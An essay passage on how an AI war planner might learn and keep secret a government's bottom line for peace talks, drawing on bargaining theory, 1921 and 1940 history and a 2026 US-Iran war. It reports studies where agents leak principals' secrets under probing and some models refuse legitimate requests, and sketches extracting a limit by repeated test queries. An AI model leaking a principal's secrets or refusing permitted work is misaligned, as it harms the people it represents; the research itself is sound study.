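The researchers classified 1,160 of their 3,615 game files as output from a mock program rather than a real model, and they limited their main conclusions to the English-language games for that reason. But 317 of the 2,572 English games were also mock runs. The main sample appears to include these runs, because it has 77,137 choices, exactly the number that all the English games would yield after 23 exclusions.

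Even with clean data, the weights would describe the models rather than any leader. Adl and Williams pooled each model's choices across all six roles, so Claude's 4.64 covers its play as Russia as well as Greenland, and they had no human players for comparison. The prompt's wording also strongly affected the choices. Escalatory actions rose from 10.7% of choices to 28.6% when the prompt presented an American acquisition as a real possibility, and were at 10.9% when it stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination. If Northland simulated its president this way, the simulated president's willingness to go to war could depend on how the briefing was worded.

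So neither exercise validates a model of a real leader. The Greenland method may be more useful for checking a planner's own leanings before the planner estimates the president's. In the English games, Claude escalated 8.4% of the time and Kimi 31.7%, so a government that used Kimi to simulate its president would probably get a more aggressive simulation than one that used Claude.

Past leaders such as Polk make poor test cases because a language model's training data probably includes accounts of what happened. A government could run a better test on its own leader. Northland's president could privately answer sixty comparisons, and the planner could learn from forty of them and try to predict the other twenty. The president might still decide differently when a real offer arrived, but the test would at least involve the leader whose preferences the planner needs to learn.

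### Drafts for the leader to correct

Learned preferences are much easier to defend if the planner treats them as a draft. In CSIS's *Machine Learning Meets War Termination*, researchers gave a language model 333 peace agreements from 1989 to 2018 and 79 news articles about Ukraine, and asked it for three possible settlements. The minimal one included a ceasefire and a Russian withdrawal, but no guarantees or monitoring. The moderate one added a buffer zone, monitoring and a non-aggression pact. Under it, Ukraine would become neutral and recover only part of its land. In the most ambitious one, Ukraine and Russia would sign a mutual defence pact.

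A president who would never write a list of acceptable terms may be quite willing to cross out unacceptable ones, and the planner can learn about the president's preferences from each deletion. For example, a Ukrainian leader would be very unlikely to agree to defend Russia, and could quickly cross out a clause that required it.

A planner can also find contradictions in a busy president's answers that the president would miss. Suppose Northland's president prefers 60% of the province without a guarantee to 40% with one, at odds of 3 to 1, and prefers 40% with a guarantee to fighting on, at odds of 9 to 1. Under the Bradley–Terry formula the odds multiply, so the president should prefer 60% without a guarantee to fighting on at odds of 27 to 1. If the president says the opposite, one of the answers may be a slip, or the president may have pictured Southland's army across the border when answering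 one question and forgotten about it when answering another.

On its own, the formula would find the values that best fit all the answers, which would hide the conflict between them. The planner should instead show the president the conflicting answers side by side and ask which one to change. Sometimes none of them is wrong. The Ukrainians who rejected trading the Donbas but favoured "territorial compromises" may have had a smaller concession in mind, and one more question could have shown whether they did.

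Asking questions is also a faster way to find out why the president rejected the offer of 55. The planner could privately ask how likely the president thinks victory is. If the answer is 70%, the president is more optimistic than the forecast. If it is 60%, the planner could ask whether 55 would be acceptable as a final offer. If the president still says no, he or she considers the likely losses from war small. If the president says yes, the earlier rejection was a bluff.

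A draft can influence the person correcting it. A president who sees "minimum share: 58" may simply agree, especially if the preference forms only when the president is asked. The planner could reduce this influence by showing several drafts with different minimums, in random order, and asking what is wrong with each. Until the president has confirmed a line, the planner should use it only to choose its next question, and should refer any real offer to the cabinet.

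## Keeping a bottom line secret once a machine holds it

Suppose Northland's president has confirmed a minimum share of 50, and the planner uses that number to judge every operation and offer. Southland would concede up to 75. If Southland learns the number, it can offer 50 and refuse to go higher, and Northland will do no better by fighting. An even split of the zone of agreement would have given Northland 62.5, so it gets 12.5 points less because of the leak. The leak doesn't prolong the war and may shorten it, because Southland now knows what would end the fighting. Secrecy therefore protects Northland's share of the settlement but can delay the settlement itself.

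### Why governments misstate their limits

Northland gains even more if Southland believes a false number. If Southland thinks Northland's minimum is 70, it may offer 70. But Southland can bluff too, and insist that it could never concede more than 55. The war continues for as long as both hold to these claims, even though the zone is 25 points wide.

Each government would make such claims whatever its real limit, so neither has much reason to believe the other. Even if Northland announced truthfully that it would settle for 50, Southland would probably treat 50 as an opening demand and push for 40. Sometimes a government has the opposite incentive, as when it is preparing a surprise attack and tries to look weaker and more willing to settle than it is.

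### Secrets about costs and secrets about strength

Fearon (1995) treated these secrets as a cause of war but didn't examine how long they could prolong one. Fearon and Jin (2021) do so in *Armed Conflict Bargaining*. In their model, one side makes offers, and each refusal leads to another period of fighting, in which either side may win outright. The side receiving the offers has a secret about either its costs of fighting or its military strength.

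A war caused by a secret about costs ends almost at once if offers can follow one another quickly. In an earlier example, Northland could make only one demand and didn't know whether Southland's costs were 5 or 25. It gambled on 85, which only a high-cost Southland would accept. Suppose Northland can make another demand an hour later. If Southland refuses 85, Northland would rather take 65 than keep fighting, so it will lower its demand. A high-cost Southland can foresee this, wait the hour and save 20 points. Northland therefore has to start near 65, which Southland will accept whatever its costs. Economists call this result the Coase conjecture, after Ronald Coase's argument about a monopolist whose customers wait for it to cut its prices.

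Secrets about strength are worse. Suppose Northland would win 80% of the time against a weak Southland but only 40% against a strong one, and the costs are still 10 and 15.

| Southland's army | What fighting is worth to Northland | Southland concedes up to |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 70 | 95 |
| Strong | 30 | 55 |

A demand for 55 would end the war whether Southland's army is strong or weak. But if Northland thinks there is a 75% chance that the army is weak, fighting is worth 60 on average, so it won't settle for 55. Demanding 65 doesn't work either, because only a weak Southland would accept, and Northland would then realise that fighting is worth 70 and go back on the deal. A weak Southland could safely accept a demand for 70 or more, but it does better by pretending to be strong and waiting for 55.

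So the fighting goes on, while Northland makes demands that nobody expects Southland to accept. Each month that Southland's army survives, it looks more likely to be strong. Once the chance that it is weak falls below 62.5%, Northland drops its demand to 55 and the war ends.

Fearon and Jin find that secrets of this kind can sustain a war for years under realistic assumptions. They think this fits the historical pattern, in which enemies typically fight for long periods over incompatible demands and then suddenly begin serious talks. Min's finding that enemies negotiated on only 17% of war days also fits this pattern.

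Northland's planner holds both kinds of secret. Its casualty weights show how costly the cabinet considers the war, and its forecast draws on the real state of the army. The reservation point is the chance of winning minus the costs, so a spy who stole only the number 50 couldn't tell whether Northland had a 60% chance of winning and costs of 10, or an 80% chance and costs of 30. A spy who copied the planner's whole memory would learn both the chance and the costs.

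### Japan's instructions in 1921

The United States once read Japan's fallback positions in the middle of a negotiation. When the Washington Naval Conference opened on 12 November 1921, Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, proposed scrapping warships and fixing the strength of the American, British and Japanese battle fleets at 10:10:6, usually written 5:5:3. Japan's delegation, under Admiral Baron Kato, wanted a 10:7 ratio of American to Japanese strength. Naval officers in both countries thought the difference might decide a war between the two.

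Herbert Yardley, a former State Department code clerk, ran a secret codebreaking bureau in New York that was later known as the American Black Chamber. It had been translating Japanese diplomatic messages since February 1920. According to *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley*, an article from the National Security Agency, Tokyo sent the most important message on 28 November, and Yardley's staff decoded and translated it on 2 December. Tokyo wanted to "avoid any clash with Great Britain and America, especially America", and gave Kato a ranked list.

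| Tokyo's order of preference | American to Japanese strength | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:7 | |
| 2 | 10:6.5 | |
| 3 | 10:6 | Japan keeps the new battleship Mutsu, and the powers freeze or reduce their Pacific fortifications |
| 4 | 10:6 | Hughes's original proposal, to be avoided if possible |

Yardley later said stud poker is fairly easy once you know the other player's hidden card. On the day his staff finished the translation, Kato told Hughes that Japan's security required 10:7, but Hughes insisted on 10:6. Tokyo gave up on 10:7 in the second week of December, and the three powers agreed on 10:6 by 15 December.

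Japan still did better than the last position on its list. It kept the Mutsu, and the United States and Britain agreed not to fortify the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong any further. This outcome was close to the third position. Hughes gave up little by conceding on fortifications, because Congress was unwilling to pay for them anyway.

The codebreaking may have mattered less than Yardley's remark suggests, though the telegram probably gave Hughes the confidence to wait. An essay on naval diplomacy in the *United States Cryptologic History* series argues that 5:5:3 might have emerged without the codebreaking, since Britain and the United States both demanded that ratio and had strong bargaining positions. The *New York Times* had guessed Japan's limit. The American ambassador in Tokyo reported that the Japanese government wanted an agreement and wouldn't support Kato in an extreme position.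 Kato himself had told reporters on 17 November that Japan needed slightly more than 60%. The essay adds that Japan would have fallen much further behind in an arms race, so it did fairly well under the ratio it had tried to avoid.

Britain's codebreakers were better than Yardley's and could read Japan's main codes, but they never got these instructions. Tokyo sent them only to Washington, over cables that Britain couldn't tap. Hughes's position was safer still, because he had settled it at home before the conference and didn't need to telegraph it to anyone. Kato's whole list was exposed because Tokyo put it in one message. An AI planner that used such a list every day would keep all of it in memory throughout the war.

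### What AI negotiators disclose in conversation

An AI system can also tell the other side its bottom line outright. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) introduces PrincipalBench, a test in which an agent receives private facts and instructions from the person it represents, then talks to someone who flatters, pressures and probes it. In one example, a car seller has told her agent that she would accept $12,000, and the buyer asks the agent for her lowest price. The test also includes harmless requests from the person the agent represents, so that an agent can't do well by refusing everything.

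Of 13 models, nine failed in at most about 20% of cases and three failed in 54% to 75%. Those three disclosed secrets in only 3% of conversations, compared with 12% for the better group, but they refused legitimate requests in 67%. Li and Shi found that detailed instructions and extra training only traded one fault for the other. A planner that refuses legitimate requests might not tell Northland's own envoy which offers to bring home.

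*MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025) measured how much private information agents gave away in 200 tasks where three to seven of them had to agree on something like a budget or a power line. Telling the agents which items to keep secret reduced disclosure only modestly.

| Model | Disclosed without a warning | Disclosed with a warning | Disclosed in full despite the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
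| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 25.0% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 35.7% | 31.6% | 10.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.5% | 32.5% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0% | 50.7% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4 | 61.4% | 56.0% | 8.0% |

Most of these disclosures were hints, such as an agent remarking that it was under pressure to finish quickly. The tasks also made secrecy difficult, because the private facts directly affected what the group had to agree on. A peace negotiation has the same problem, since Northland can't get a security guarantee without showing that it wants one.

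How much disclosing a limit hurts a negotiator depends on the opponent. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tested agents in consumer disputes against a scripted opponent. Once an agent disclosed its limit, the opponent offered exactly that and never moved. A careful rule-based agent captured 70% of the gains available to it, but none when it added one sentence stating its limit. The 17 language models in the study disclosed their limits in 2% to 80% of negotiations.

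Real language models were much less ruthless opponents when Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had five of them haggle over groceries. When only one side knew the other's limit, the side that didn't know got the better deal. A buyer played by Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 52% of the gains when both sides knew each other's limits and 70% when only the seller knew the buyer's. Uninformed buyers and sellers usually opened with bold offers, while informed ones opened more gently and conceded more. Northland shouldn't rely on such gentleness, since Hughes exploited the bottom line he knew, and Southland could train a model to do the same.

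Training can also help the side with the secret. In *Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 disclosed a tenant's budget while negotiating the rent. The researchers trained smaller models against an opponent that tried to reconstruct the secrets from each reply, reducing their reward for whatever it recovered. This cut leakage in single exchanges by 31 to 44 percentage points.

None of these percentages predicts how often a war planner would leak. Southland would have spies, years to prepare and far more to gain than a landlord. But Northland can forbid its planner from ever talking to the other side, an option that a tenant's agent lacks. The tests are most useful as a warning against relying on "do not reveal this" in the planner's instructions.

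### What offers and attacks reveal

A negotiator that never mentions its limit may still reveal it through its offers. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (Rani, 2026) describes an example in which Alice's agent can pay up to $3,000 for health insurance and offers $2,600, then $2,850, then $2,950. The shrinking steps suggest a limit near $3,000, even if the budget itself is encrypted.

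Rani simulated 3,000 negotiations in which the agents' limits ranged from $2,000 to $8,000, and trained three kinds of classifier to estimate each limit from the offers, their timing and the outcome. The classifiers' estimates were off by no more than 5% of the range in 82% to 83% of cases. Always guessing the middle would be that close about 10% of the time. On Northland's scale, an opponent with the same accuracy would usually know the bottom line to within five points.

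Inferring the secret limit was easier in the simulation than it would be in practice. Every agent followed the same formula and conceded all the way to its limit by the last round, so a full-length negotiation revealed the number. The classifiers also learned from about 2,000 earlier negotiations, and Southland has no such archive of Northland's diplomacy. But if Northland's negotiator runs on a model that anyone can buy, Southland could create an archive by giving that model a thousand different bottom lines and recording how it bargains with each.

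Military operations can also reveal a bottom line. Suppose Northland's cabinet considers 1,000 soldiers' lives equal to one point of the province, and the planner applies this rate consistently. It attacks a ridge worth one point, losing 900 soldiers, and leaves alone a town worth one point because taking it would kill 1,200. After a dozen such choices, Southland can guess the rate. If Southland also expects Northland to have a 60% chance of winning and to lose another 10,000 soldiers, it can subtract 10 from 60 and estimate Northland's bottom line at 50 points. The estimate would be rough, because Southland has to guess the value the planner assigned to each objective. But a human general would be harder to read, because he might attack one ridge out of pride and skip another out of tiredness.

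The planner could reveal Northland's bottom line more directly by reacting to offers. If it suspends an offensive whenever Southland's latest offer is better than fighting on, Southland can offer 45, then 50, and see which offer stops the offensive. Northland could hide its interest by attacking for a few more weeks after every offer, but soldiers would die in attacks that served no other purpose.

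### Telling the negotiator less

The planner needs the reservation point to judge operations, but it doesn't also have to negotiate with Southland. Northland could keep its bottom line of 50 in a planner with no outside contact and give a separate negotiating agent only its next permitted position. The agent would start with authority to accept 70 and receive 65 when the cabinet decided to release it. Southland couldn't extract the 50 from the agent through flattery or hacking because the agent wouldn't have it.

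If Tokyo had done this in 1921, the message that Yardley read on 2 December might have contained only 10:6.5. He would still have read the next message, but Hughes would have had to reject 10:6.5 without knowing that a better offer was coming.

The main drawback is that the negotiator can't recognise a good offer. If Southland offers 58 while the agent's authority stops at 65, the agent must refer the offer to the cabinet rather than reject it. Someone who knows the bottom line also has to choose the sequence of demands, because the best sequence depends on the value of fighting on. Referring an offer can also reveal information. If the agent rejects 45 in a second but takes an hour over 58, Southland learns something from the delay, so every answer should take the same time.

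Varying the concessions at random makes the pattern harder to read. When Rani added large random changes to the early offers and smaller ones to the later offers, the classifiers' success rate fell to between 33% and 40%. They had learned only from the regular offers, so classifiers trained on the random ones would probably do better. The random changes also reduced the share of negotiations that reached agreement from 97% to 90% and made negotiations about 43% longer. An insurance customer can accept that, but each additional failed negotiation could mean another season of war for Northland.

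A simpler method might work nearly as well. Northland could lower its demands on a schedule fixed in advance, such as 75, 70, 65 and so on, whatever its bottom line. Until Northland stopped, Southland would learn only that the bottom line was no higher than the latest demand. Once Northland stopped, Southland would still have to decide whether it was bluffing.

### A test that reveals only whether a deal exists

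Northland and Southland might both want to know whether talks are worth holding. In 1982 the computer scientist Andrew Yao showed how two millionaires could find out which of them was richer without either revealing their wealth. The same kind of cryptography could compare Northland's minimum with Southland's maximum and return only yes or no. With the limits at 50 and 75, the answer would be yes, and neither government would see the other's number.

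The protection disappears if Southland can repeat the test with different inputs. Suppose Northland's bottom line is 60 and it enters 60 every time. Southland can start in the middle of the scale and halve the remaining range with each answer.

| Test | Southland enters | Do the limits overlap? | Northland's line lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | No | 50 and 100 |
| 2 | 75 | Yes | 50 and 75 |
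| 3 | 62.5 | Yes | 50 and 62.5 |
| 4 | 56.3 | No | 56.3 and 62.5 |
| 5 | 59.4 | No | 59.4 and 62.5 |
| 6 | 60.9 | Yes | 59.4 and 60.9 |
| 7 | 60.2 | Yes | 59.4 and 60.2 |

Seven yes-or-no answers can narrow any number between 0 and 100 to a range of about 0.8, because each answer halves the range. The same search works inside Northland's own government. If a locked program holds the bottom line and the negotiating agent can use it only to check whether an offer is acceptable, anyone who takes over the agent can find the number with seven made-up offers.

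Limiting each side to one test prevents the search, but bottom lines change during a war, so a test result from March is of little use in June. A monthly test would be a reasonable compromise, since the bottom line would often change before Southland could finish its search.

A single test still gives both sides a reason to lie. If Northland enters 65 instead of 50 and the answer is yes, it learns that Southland would concede at least 65. But if Southland also lies, entering 60 instead of 75, the answer is no, even though the true limits leave a 25-point zone. That result could do more harm than having no test, because both cabinets might treat it as proof that talks are pointless.

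### The limit on every procedure

A better procedure might reward honesty, but Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983) that no procedure can do this perfectly. They considered a buyer and a seller who each know only their own limit. The two limits are statistically independent, and their possible ranges overlap, so a deal may or may not be possible. Under these conditions, no procedure can produce a deal whenever one is possible while also making honesty each side's best policy, leaving neither side expecting to lose by taking part, and running without outside money.

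Northland will admit to a low minimum only if it doesn't lose territory by doing so, and Southland will admit to a high maximum only on the same condition. Rewarding both sides enough to make them honest takes more than the deal is worth.

The standard example shows how much is lost. Let Northland's minimum m and Southland's maximum M each be equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. Both governments submit a number in secret. If Southland's number is at least as high as Northland's, they settle halfway between the two, and otherwise the war continues. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson found that each side does best to shade its number in a straight line, if the other does so too:

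Northland submits ⅔m + 25

Southland submits ⅔M + 8⅓

With limits of 50 and 75, both submit 58⅓ and settle there. If Southland's maximum were 74, it would submit 57⅔ and the two sides would not settle, despite a 24-point zone. They settle only when the zone is at least 25 points wide. The procedure captures 27/32 (84%) of the possible gains, and Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other procedure does better in this example.

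The missing 16% consists of many narrow zones, so the procedure misses 7/16, or 44%, of the cases in which a settlement exists. A trader loses little when a sale worth a few dollars falls through. But in a war, a narrow zone means that the cabinets consider the remaining costs of fighting small, and the soldiers may disagree.

The theorem doesn't apply if both governments already know that some share would suit everyone. If it's certain that Northland's minimum is below 55 and Southland's maximum is above 60, they can agree on 57 without disclosing anything. The grocery sales in Miceli-Barone and colleagues' experiment were like this, since every buyer's limit was above every seller's, and the models reached a deal at least 97.5% of the time. The theorem also assumes that Southland's secret doesn't affect what fighting is worth to Northland. A secret about strength does affect it, but Fearon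 and Jin report that studies of that case also found that no procedure can guarantee peace.

### Mediators and conditional disclosure

A mediator can avoid part of the problem. When a weak Southland reveals its weakness, a strong Northland demands more, so Southland keeps fighting to hide it. *Mediation and Peace* (Johannes Hörner, Massimo Morelli and Francesco Squintani, 2015) studies a mediator who hears each side in confidence and then recommends a settlement. The mediator can sometimes recommend the same even split to a strong Northland whether Southland is strong or weak. Northland then can't tell whether Southland is weak, and it accepts.

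They proved that in their model a mediator who can only make recommendations does as well as an arbitrator who can enforce them, and that simple direct talks achieve less because they offer no confidentiality. Some risk of war remains even with the best mediator. The result depends on both governments trusting the mediator to keep their secrets. A program could play this role, and both sides could inspect its code beforehand, but its memory would hold both governments' secrets, making it a more useful target for spies than either planner.

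AI systems might not need a mediator. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023), Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton consider programs that can commit to revealing private information only if the other program meets certain conditions. Northland's program could commit to proving its bottom line to any program that does the same and is bound to split the zone evenly. With limits of 50 and 75, both would disclose and settle at 62.5. If Southland's program were built to learn Northland's limit and then offer only 50, Northland's program would detect this and disclose nothing. DiGiovanni and Clifton show that such commitments can support fully efficient agreements under suitable conditions. This doesn't contradict Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, which assumes that a side can always lie, because these programs can prove what they disclose.

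Letting the other side read a program also carries risks. DiGiovanni (2026), in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, gives the example of a program that demands everything if it can prove that the other side would eventually give in, and otherwise accepts no less than half. It could easily exploit a Northland program that openly preferred any settlement above 50 to war. DiGiovanni also suggests that an agent might avoid learning about the other side's commitments for a time, to show that early threats can't influence it. His model leaves out private information, so it doesn't cover how such an agent should handle a secret bottom line.

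For Northland, the weakest point is the link between the program and the president. A program might one day prove that its memory contains the number 60, but it can't prove that the president wouldn't take 50. A president who can no longer lie to Southland through the planner can lie to the planner instead, and then the two governments are back to submitting shaded numbers.

Facts about military strength are easier to check than a president's willingness to settle, and according to Fearon and Jin, they are also the secrets that keep wars going. The two planners could enter their ammunition stocks and troop numbers into a sealed program that both had inspected, and the program would report only a joint estimate of who was winning. The two sides would still need a way to verify the figures, and inspectors who count shells also learn where the shells are. Southland might reasonably refuse to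 admit inspectors while Northland's planner was still choosing targets.

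## Bottom lines that are undecided, disputed or deliberately vague

A sealed program can protect Northland's bottom line only if Northland has one. The president may never have worked out what a security guarantee is worth, or each minister may have a different minimum. The coalition may also have agreed on vague wording because exact wording would split it.

### Answers that depend on the question

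In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed people pairs of gambles. In a typical pair, one gamble offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The other offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Both are worth about $3.95 on average. Many people chose the safer gamble but then put a higher price on the riskier one. In one experiment, 127 of 173 participants did this every time they chose the safer gamble. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino.

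In 1988, Slovic, Amos Tversky and Shmuel Sattath found a similar effect in decisions about saving lives. One road safety programme would hold deaths to 500 a year for $55 million, and another would hold them to 570 for $12 million. When people had to choose, 67% took the first, which implies that saving 70 lives was worth at least $43 million to them. Other participants saw the same programmes with one cost missing and filled in the figure that would make the two equally good. Only 4% gave a figure that implied a preference for the first.

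A planner could likewise get two different bottom lines from Northland's president. Suppose the president's choices between operations imply that the expected deaths from fighting on are as bad as losing 20 points of the province, but the president writes "5" when asked for the number directly. With a 60% chance of winning, Northland's bottom line is 40 by the first method and 55 by the second.

*Value Elicitation* (1991), by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, describes two views of how people answer questions about what they value. One is that they already have a value for anything they might be asked about, and the other is that they have a few basic values and must work out the rest on the spot. Ready-made values are more likely when the issue is familiar, the person has lived with the consequences, and those consequences are few and easy to compare. A peace settlement meets few of these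 conditions. The president has probably never ended a war before and has to weigh land against lives while being both a commander and a party leader. Some parts of the answer may still be firm, such as a refusal to abandon the prisoners.

Fischhoff warned of mistakes in both directions. If the planner treats an improvised answer as firm, it gets false precision. If it treats a firm answer as half-formed and keeps reframing the question, it may change a view the president already held. Robin Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1993) compared good questioners to architects, who help people build values, rather than archaeologists, who uncover existing ones. The planner could at least ask for each trade-off in two forms. If the answers give bottom lines of 40 and 55, it should record the range and show the president both figures.

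### American aims in the war against Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *Trump's evolving endgame for the Iran war, in 6 quotes* (Scribner, 2026) lists the four objectives President Trump gave on 2 March: to destroy Iran's missiles and its capacity to make more, destroy its navy, ensure that it never got a nuclear weapon, and stop it arming and directing groups abroad. Trump expected the campaign to take four to five weeks.

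Iran responded by largely closing the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil. By April, Trump was saying the US had met all its military objectives, and he had made reopening the strait a condition for ending the fighting. An Associated Press review, in Salina Post's *After six months of Iran war, US goals have shifted* (2026), found that Trump also added the protection of Middle Eastern allies to the list of goals in March. Destroying Iran's defence industry was on some lists but not others, and officials gradually said less about the armed groups.

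On 17 June the two governments signed a memorandum of understanding. The American text, published in Gulf News' *US releases text of US-Iran memorandum of understanding*, declared an immediate and permanent end to military operations and allowed up to 60 days to negotiate a final deal. The United States would lift its naval blockade within 30 days, end sanctions on a schedule to be agreed, and work with regional partners on a reconstruction plan worth at least $300 billion. Iran reaffirmed that it would not acquire nuclear weapons and promised merchant ships free passage "for 60 days only". The text left the strait's later administration to talks between Iran and Oman, and uranium enrichment to the final deal. Iran's state news agency published a version that matches on all these points, according to Global Times' *Iran's official news agency releases full text of US-Iran MoU* (2026).

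The two sides soon contradicted each other. On 23 June, ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported that Trump said Iran had agreed to nuclear inspections, while Tehran said it had no plans to allow them at damaged sites. By the end of the month they had exchanged fire around the strait and agreed to stop, but still disagreed about who had authority there (IANS's *Hormuz truce holds as US, Iran resume talks* (2026) describes the truce as fragile). On 8 July, Trump said of dealing with Iran, "As far as I'm concerned, it's over." By 11 July he had declared the ceasefire over but said talks would continue (Holland and Alashray, *Trump says US, Iran agree to continue talks but ceasefire over*, 2026). The Straits Times' *US seeks free Strait of Hormuz access from Iran* (2026) reported that the US now wanted Iran to pledge publicly not to attack ships or charge them tolls.

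*Trump rules out extending Iran framework agreement* (Benari, 2026) reports that Trump refused to extend the framework in mid-August, as the 60 days ran out. On 19 August he announced a campaign of "Economic Warfare and Isolation" instead. On 12 November he said the United States didn't need a deal, and told Vice President JD Vance, who had helped negotiate the memorandum, to concentrate on domestic issues. *Trump: US no longer seeking an agreement with Iran* (Benari, 2026) gives his latest position, from 1 December. He ruled out seeking an agreement "in any way, shape, or form" and said that replacing Iran's leaders was not an aim, although he wouldn't object if it happened. The blockade continues, and he has suggested that strikes could resume in January.

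Suppose Iran had offered throughout the war to reopen the strait fully if the United States lifted its blockade, leaving nuclear questions for later. The table shows how a planner might have answered if it had taken each position literally.

| Date | American position | Literal answer to the offer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Four objectives, including no nuclear weapon | Refuse |
| 17 June | Signs a memorandum with similar terms and larger concessions | Accept |
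| 8 July | "It's over" | Refuse |
| 9 August (private, as reported) | Could end the war without a nuclear deal if the strait reopens | Accept |
| 19 August | Economic campaign | Unclear |
| 12 November | No deal needed | Refuse |
| 1 December | Not seeking any agreement | Refuse |

The answer changes at least four times in nine months. A planner that followed only public statements would also have missed the position in the August row, which comes from officials who spoke to the Wall Street Journal.

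### Changed aims and changed rhetoric

Reopening the strait was a new aim, since the strait was open when Trump went to war in February. By June, the US was promising to lift its blockade and help rebuild Iran, partly in return for free passage. Governments don't usually offer that much for something they don't really want.

A list of war aims drawn up for the planner in February would have left out the Strait of Hormuz, but a specific question about the strait might have helped. *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed* (Shuker and Milburn, 2026) reports that the administration underestimated Iran's willingness to close the strait, although the US military had for decades identified this as the key risk in a war with Iran. Officials familiar with the early planning thought that warships already in position could probably have kept it open. If the planner had required the president to state how much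 he would give up to reopen the strait, he might have invented the figure, but he would also have had a reason to ask where the ships were.

Trump has said throughout the war that Iran must not get a nuclear weapon, but he seems to have changed his mind about whether he needed an agreement to prevent it. By August he was telling aides that Iran probably couldn't revive its programme, that American intelligence would notice an attempt, and that the threat of more strikes would deter one, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump reportedly willing to walk away from Iran war*. That forecast made a settlement without nuclear terms acceptable to him, even though he valued a non-nuclear Iran as much as before.

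That forecast may be wrong. In November, international inspectors reported regular vehicle traffic at the tunnels where they believe Iran stores enriched uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). The forecast also covers a limited period. *Trump weighs declaring 'victory' in Iran war even without nuclear deal* (Ben Ari, 2026) describes Trump as confident that Iran can't rebuild "at least during the remainder of his presidency". A planner's instructions would need to specify whether to judge a settlement over two years or twenty.

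The missile aim is harder to classify. The published terms of the memorandum contain no limit on missiles. Trump may have given up on a limit, or he may have thought that bombing had already achieved the aim and a settlement didn't need to mention it. He said in late March that 90% of Iran's missiles and launchers were gone, but in mid-May he gave a lower figure, 82% of its missiles.

The statements since November could be mostly rhetoric, because negotiators have long claimed not to need a deal in order to get a better one. Qatar was still mediating when Trump first made the claim, and indirect contacts continued into December. But Trump also went beyond rhetoric by reassigning Vance, a negotiator who had recently written to Iran to propose direct talks. The two men also disagreed publicly on 4 November, when Vance blamed the war for their party's losses in the midterm elections, while Trump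 said that he would "do it again".

Outsiders can't easily tell whether American aims are undecided, disputed or deliberately vague. Two diplomats familiar with the mediation in the Iran war said it had seemed on track early in the week of 9 November but was in limbo by the end of it, according to Gulf News' *Trump's changing Iran war stance leaves Gulf peace efforts in limbo*. An American AI planner could ask the president what he would accept, but his answer might change within days.

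### The War Cabinet in May 1940

In late May 1940, German armies had trapped most of the British army in France near Dunkirk, and France was close to collapse. The five members of Britain's War Cabinet had to decide whether to approach Mussolini, whose country was still neutral, to find out whether Hitler would offer tolerable terms. Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, wanted to explore this, but Winston Churchill, who had been prime minister for just over two weeks, did not.

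According to the minutes, Halifax said on 26 May that the aim was now less to defeat Germany completely than to safeguard the independence of the empire. On 27 May he reminded Churchill of saying the day before that he would be thankful to escape Britain's difficulties, even by giving up some territory, if the country kept the essentials of its strength. Halifax said Churchill now seemed to rule out everything except fighting to the finish. Churchill replied that peace in exchange for returning Germany's old colonies and accepting its control of Central Europe would be "one thing", but that Hitler was most unlikely to offer it. He would not join France in asking for terms, but would consider them if told what they were.

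On paper, then, Halifax and Churchill had similar bottom lines, since both would accept a costly peace that preserved Britain's independence. They differed mainly in their forecasts. Halifax thought Britain might get better terms than it would three months later if it sought them before France left the war and German bombers reached British aircraft factories. Churchill put the odds against decent terms at a thousand to one. He also thought that if Britain went to a conference and then walked out over the terms, its will to fight would be gone. Clement Attlee and Arthur Greenwood, the Labour members, also feared for public morale. Neville Chamberlain, the previous prime minister, was willing to consider decent terms but came to doubt that this was the time to seek them.

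If a planner had recorded only the least each man would accept, it would have shown little disagreement between them. It would have left out Churchill's main objection, that asking for terms would itself weaken Britain's alternative to a deal.

On the evening of 28 May, Churchill told the War Cabinet that the ministers outside it had emphatically supported fighting on, and the approach to Mussolini went no further. The cabinet never wrote down what terms it would accept, and it did not need to in order to decide the question it faced that week.

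The minutes are an imperfect guide to what these men wanted. They are a civil servant's summary, and they leave out the first quarter of an hour of one discussion on 26 May, when he wasn't in the room. Halifax was also close to resigning, and Churchill may have overstated his flexibility to keep him. A planner that learned preferences from the minutes could mistake what Churchill said to placate Halifax for Churchill's bottom line.

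### Three ministers and an offer of 50

The disagreement within Northland is easier to measure. Suppose three ministers decide on peace offers, and Southland has offered 50. The lowest offer each minister would accept is the chance of winning minus the losses from fighting on.

| Minister | Estimated chance of winning | Cost of fighting on | Minimum | Minimum if the chance is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
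| Finance | 50% | 5 | 45 | 55 |
| Foreign | 75% | 20 | 55 | 40 |
| Defence | 85% | 15 | 70 | 45 |

If all three ministers must agree to a settlement, Northland's bottom line is 70, the defence minister's minimum. If a majority is enough, it is 55. If the most flexible minister decides, it is 45, and Northland accepts the offer of 50 only under this rule, which is the same as requiring all three ministers to agree before the war can continue. "Unanimity" therefore gives a bottom line of 70 or 45, depending on whether the ministers vote on peace or on war.

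The planner might try to avoid the choice by averaging the minimums, which gives a line of about 57. But the defence minister could then raise the average to 67 by claiming a minimum of 100 instead of 70. Majority rule is harder to manipulate, because the same exaggeration would leave the middle figure at 55.

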